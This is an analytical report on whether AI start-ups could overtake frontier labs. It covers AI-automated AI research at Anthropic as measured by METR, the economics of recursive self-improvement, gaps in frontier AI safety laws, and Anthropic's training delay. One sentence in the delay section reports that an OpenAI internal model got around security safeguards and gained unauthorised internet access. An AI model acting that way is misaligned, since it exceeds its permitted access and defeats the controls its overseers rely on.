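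People can carry an idea out of a company even when it publishes nothing. Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency improvements had come to spread mainly through staff changing jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. This helped Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI, but it would hurt a small newcomer with a secret. SSI lost one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, in June 2025. According to press reports, Meta hired him after Sutskever refused to sell it the company. Several founders of Thinking Machines have also left, some for Meta and some back to OpenAI. When a company has only a few dozen researchers, one or two of them may know enough to rebuild its method elsewhere.

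A leader's commitment to its current systems could slow it down more than any of this. Most of what the leaders have bought is general-purpose computing power, which would probably run a new method too, and SSI's move from Google's chips to Nvidia's suggests that even unusual research isn't tied to one kind of chip. Software, training data and habits are harder to reuse. Established firms often struggle when an innovation combines familiar parts in a new way, and a company whose teams all work on improving language models may misjudge an approach that starts from video or from trial and error.

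Leaders can reduce this risk by working on several approaches at once. Google DeepMind has its own world models, including Genie 3, announced in August 2025, which generates scenes that a user can move around in. If LeCun is right about world models, Google may need less time to respond than OpenAI or Anthropic.

LeCun's ideas are also public. He has argued for them for years, and Meta released V-JEPA 2 for anyone to download. Most of the industry doubts him, and that protects AMI Labs for now. Such doubt can last longer than a secret can be kept. Google, for example, was slow to build on the transformer even though its own researchers had invented it.

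## Will AI that does AI research make the leaders harder to catch?

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests changes to the training method. The next model then arrives sooner and is better at research, which speeds up the one after that. Leaders use their newest models before they sell them, so challengers usually have weaker models to help with their research.

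*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one frontier developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands.

### When a small lead grows

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the winner-takes-all argument. Once AI systems do the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good they are at it. The leader has the best systems, so its lead can only grow.

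For that to happen, each improvement in the model has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Rivals must be unable to copy the leader's methods or buy equally good AI. The leader also needs enough compute to test the ideas and train the resulting models.

Even then, the lag in months need not grow. Suppose two developers have identical resources and methods, but one started four months earlier. The second reaches every level of capability four months after the first, however fast both accelerate. The capability gap between them does widen as progress speeds up, from a little under 5 ECI points at a pace of 14 points a year to a little over 9 at twice that pace. The lag in months grows only if the leader also gains some other advantage, such as more computing power bought with the revenue from a better model.

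Leakage of improvements to other developers makes the leader easier to catch. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers, where each one's improvements lead to further improvements of its own and some at the others. As a made-up example, suppose 100 units of improvement at one developer lead to 80 more in the next round, then 64, and so on, so its progress fades. If two such developers each start with 100 units and also pass on 30 to the other, both get 110 in the next round and keep accelerating. Any difference between their improvements halves every round, so the leader's advantage shrinks while the industry moves faster.

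### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop is already running comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

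METR's estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks. The public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' are. Some of the difference could also come from Claude models catching up, since they had scored below the industry's trend until mid-2026.

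METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic had interviewed those involved in the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview and credited it to human researchers.

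In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests the company considers leakage a threat to its lead.

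Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones, even though a company preparing to sell shares might want to look fast. In August it publicly reported that AI had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that AI had more than doubled its pace, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

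OpenAI has disclosed less. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. OpenAI's newest model roughly matched Anthropic's in November, so any speed-up at Anthropic had not yet given it a clear lead over its closest rival.

### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.)

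Capability depends on training compute as well as methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up about ten times today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

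Other measures are lower or hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that the increase in code still implies more than a doubling of researchers' effective output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

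But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out growth in *training* compute, while a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

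speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its R&D compute, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half when this extra compute is counted. If that is right, a challenger that can buy AI labour but not the chips for experiments would gain much less from that labour than Anthropic does.

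### Can the loop sustain itself?

An acceleration can depend on a company adding more staff and chips each year, or it can continue without them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the second would happen. They follow the loop from better algorithms to better models and back, and multiply the strength of each link:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

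Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year, so the researchers set the first term at 1. They estimated the third at about 6.5 from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To keep up its pace without adding people or compute, a company needs each extra ECI point to raise its research effort by about 15%. An extra point requires algorithms roughly 15% more efficient, and past experience suggests that research gets harder at about the same rate.

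Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is roughly what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high.

The newer claim of a twelvefold gain doesn't change the answer. If that gain comes from a model at least as strong as Claude Fable 5.2, which scored roughly 32 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it amounts to at most about 8% per point. These figures are averages based on people's impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to rise as models improve. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end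 of 2028.

The same threshold determines which of two developers with equal resources grows faster. Above it, the more advanced developer does, and the gap in points widens. Below it, the follower does, because the ideas it still has to find are easier. METR's doubling is compatible with being below the threshold, since Anthropic has kept adding staff and compute.

Money can strengthen the loop, because a better model brings in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. The effect favors whichever company has the most paying customers.

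AI may also speed up only part of the work, which would limit the gains. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 to 55, and no further improvement to that process can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts like this, followed by stalls.

They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

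### Better algorithms without the compute to use them

Most models of the loop assume that capability C equals algorithms A multiplied by training compute T:

C = A × T

On this assumption, a leader whose AI finds algorithms ten times as good becomes ten times as capable on the same chips. But many past improvements worked best in large training runs, as the transformer did, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the standard formula is wrong. They contrast it with a deliberately extreme one:

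C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A equals T. After that, the developer has to add compute before it can use them. Suppose two developers start level, the leader's AI improves its algorithms tenfold, and both later double their compute:

| | Algorithms | Compute | Capability, standard formula | Capability, extreme formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either developer at the start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
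| Leader after automated research | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Leader after doubling its compute | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Rival with the old algorithms and doubled compute | 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |

Under the standard formula, the leader ends up ten times as capable as its rival. Under the extreme one, the leader gains nothing from its research until it gets more chips, and is then only twice as capable. If the rival doubled its compute first, the rival would briefly be ahead, at 200 against 100.

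The truth is probably somewhere between the two. The evidence that algorithms depend on scale may reflect what developers were looking for, since they expected more compute every year and had little reason to search for methods that work in small runs. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might find such methods. That would loosen the compute limit on the leader, but if the methods leaked, a small challenger could use them more easily than methods that need a lot of compute.

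### What challengers gain from the same technology

With AI labour, newcomers could avoid having to pay to lure scarce researchers away from the leaders. If a frontier developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, a company with a thousandth of its compute could run thousands, about as many as the frontier companies employ today. The leader would still have a thousand times more, but a company can find a new method with far fewer, particularly if the leader is using its AI to refine existing models.

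A newcomer can get far with an incumbent's technology. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used such technology to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) shows that, for almost all inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about the data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most experts had expected this answer, but he had cared enough about the problem to blog in 2019 about an attempted proof that failed.

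PSI's research system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. The system then improved the result twice. Researchers at Stanford, who had solved a special case in August, called it "a huge result". 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026) reports that one PSI employee, David Turturean, developed the system, and that AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof.

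But the system ran on a non-public Anthropic model, which PSI did not name. PSI built the software around the model and used its own infrastructure, which shows that a tiny team could add something valuable. PSI still depended on Anthropic for the part that was hardest to replace, and Anthropic could have refused access or attempted the same problem itself.

AI research is harder to automate this way, because no low-compute check like Lean can show whether a new training method works at scale. A challenger could copy PSI's approach to come up with ideas, but it would need much more compute to find out which were good.

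### When the gap between internal and released models matters

A leader gains little from its private model if rivals can buy something nearly as good. But Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration of its progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough claim that AI companies use 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as the public does. A well-funded challenger can buy far more model use than an ordinary user can, but only at the price the seller sets.

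The table gives a rough calculation of how large the gap would have to be. It compares a developer using a private model with one using the best model on sale, and is based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that each ECI point adds 9% to research effort.

| How far the private model is ahead | Research effort at 14 ECI points a year | Research effort at 28 ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
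| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |

A one-month lead matters little, since differences in staff and compute usually have a larger effect. A four-month lead would be a serious advantage if progress continued at double the old pace, and a one-year lead could be decisive. The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers, so the effects so far have probably been smaller.

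The gap that matters to a challenger is between a leader's private model and the best model *any* company sells. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public could use a Claude model of similar strength. But they had it only nine days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored within about four points of Mythos's estimated level.

The leaders' private models also seem to be close to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, and the results were similar. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the lower bounds they proved on the size of the circuits needed, and Anthropic's is slightly stronger. As long as several companies are this close and compete for customers, a leader that holds back its best model loses sales to the others and has less money to buy more chips. Challengers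 would be in much more trouble if all the leaders held back their best models at once.

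## What follows for safety rules if the leader changes?

Most rules on catastrophic risk from AI apply to developers that use enormous amounts of compute or earn a great deal of money. Lawmakers expected dangerous abilities to appear first at a few large, known companies, which fits the record so far. California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) states this assumption. According to its preamble, the law is meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and the state may then need another law.

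### Who the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same tests to decide which developers their laws cover. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027, though the main duties in the Illinois act start a year later. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

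Large developers have most of the duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from using their models internally. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

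A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each model it releases. But the fines in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

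### A rich lab with no revenue

Suppose a lab has raised $5 billion, sells nothing and wants to match Grok 4. Whether the laws cover it depends on how efficient its method is:

| Rule | Usual method (5 × 10^26 operations) | 10 times as efficient (5 × 10^25) | 100 times as efficient (5 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, full duties | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| State laws, lighter duties | Covered | Missed | Missed |
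| EU compute threshold | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| EU designation | Not needed | Not needed | Possible, if the Commission knows about the model |

A fivefold improvement is therefore enough for a lab to fall outside the state laws. If the lab also keeps its model private, it never has to publish even the basic facts, because that duty begins only when the model is released. The EU's rules also apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market.

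A developer doesn't need a revolutionary method to stay below these thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU's limit. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold every year. If efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, training that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

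The revenue test can also miss a fast-growing company. Anthropic was already one of the leaders in 2025, but if SB 53 had applied throughout that year, Anthropic would not have counted as a large frontier developer because its 2024 revenue was $386 million.

New York's original test would have caught more start-ups. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute, whatever they earned. An earlier text on the New York State Senate's website applied only to models above 10^26 operations and models distilled from them. It would have covered a lab that spent heavily to imitate the leaders, but even this text would have missed one with a far more efficient method of its own. Lawmakers later dropped both the spending test and the distillation provision.

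New York's law exempts companies that only build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Physical Superintelligence, which proved a major conjecture with Anthropic's model, would presumably be exempt. The law also exempts academic research at the state's universities, so it would not apply to a New York university team like the one in Toronto that built AlexNet.

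### Should safety-minded firms stay at the frontier?

If the law might not cover the next leader, that leader's own caution matters more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by competing in it. Other companies can adopt its published safety methods, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when the careful company is in the lead, though it still works to some extent when it is behind. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

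In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that a company could set an example from second place.

In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's choice with illustrative odds. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet for Anthropic. But Anthropic might not finish first even if it stays in the race. If it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, staying raises the overall odds of a good outcome only from 60% to about 67%. That gain disappears if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry enough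 to lower the odds by seven points.

Nobody knows the real numbers. Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from his own company and concerns rivals that compete with it for the same people. A secretive lab with no customers has less reason to copy Anthropic's practices, and if its AI learns in a very different way, safety methods designed for language models might not work on it. So Anthropic's example would probably have the least effect on the kind of newcomer that the laws also miss.

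### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed training in September because one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

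Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, which could easily decide which model ranks first when the top two are roughly level. But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

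The delay in training probably does little to postpone dangerous capabilities, largely because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, or one to two hours for each day training is delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

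Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Because such a wait interrupts the loop in which AI improves AI, forecasters expect it to have a much larger effect:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pre-training run | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
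| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not an independent check. They explain that the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be short because a company would keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much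 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

A leader that slows down alone thus risks its position and gives the world little extra time. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. Lifland goes further and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too.

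But the delay could still be worthwhile for its effect on security, because anyone who stole the weights of a leading model would catch up at once.

### The lag as warning time

When the leaders develop a dangerous ability first, everyone else gets some warning. For example, if a leader's model learns to break into a common type of software, defenders have time to repair that software before the challengers catch up. Chinese developers have recently been about half a year behind on the ECI, so defenders would have roughly that long.

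The warning is useful only if someone outside the company hears it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. California's large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, but usually only every three months, which could take up half of a six-month lag. The summaries are confidential, so the people who need to repair the software may never see them.

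If an unknown company jumps ahead, there may be no warning, and only protections already in place will help. These include software that companies can repair quickly, checks on orders for dangerous DNA, and plans for responding to a major cyberattack. Such protections work regardless of who builds the dangerous model, but they cost money even if the threat never comes. They would also help if a known leader made a sudden jump, because its safety tests might not cover the new ability.

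The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three plausible paths for AI progress by 2030 without predicting which will occur. Progress could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting would be especially risky if an unknown company suddenly jumped ahead.

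### Ways to close the gaps

A law could cover models by capability, applying to any that pass certain tests, such as tests of hacking skill, however little compute they used. The EU's power to designate models is a step in this direction. But a developer can't know whether such a law applies until it has trained and tested the model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and to prefer ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Compute fits those criteria much better than capability does. A sensible compromise might be to use a low compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, and the test results to decide who has further duties.

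The same review is supposed to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced companies. A lab with $5 billion in the bank is plainly well-resourced, so the department could recommend replacing the revenue test with one based on money raised or spent, like the one New York once planned. The objection is that safety paperwork adds to the fixed costs of entry, which could protect the incumbents. But a threshold of hundreds of millions of dollars would spare most start-ups.

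**Governments could require companies to report large computing purchases.** In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have missed the lab with the hundredfold better method, because about 1,600 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could carry out the necessary 5 × 10^24 operations in ninety days. That would cost about $7 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. A threshold low enough to catch that lab would also cover many ordinary businesses and universities. But a newcomer that wants to stay ahead once the leaders copy its method has to expand quickly, and reports from chip makers and cloud companies could reveal that expansion.

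**Whistleblower protection.** Employees may be outsiders' only source of information about a secretive lab. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But it covers only staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only at companies that cross the compute threshold. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Lawmakers could extend protection to everyone who works on general-purpose AI, but in a lab of thirty people, managers could easily guess who had spoken. A leaked report could also spread the method that made the lab dangerous.

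Waiting periods and similar limits could make a change of leader more likely if they apply only to today's leaders. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is nearly as long as Kimi K3's lag behind the record when it was released. A 60-day wait for American companies alone could therefore use up most of such a lead, although Chinese developers that learn from American models would slow down as well.
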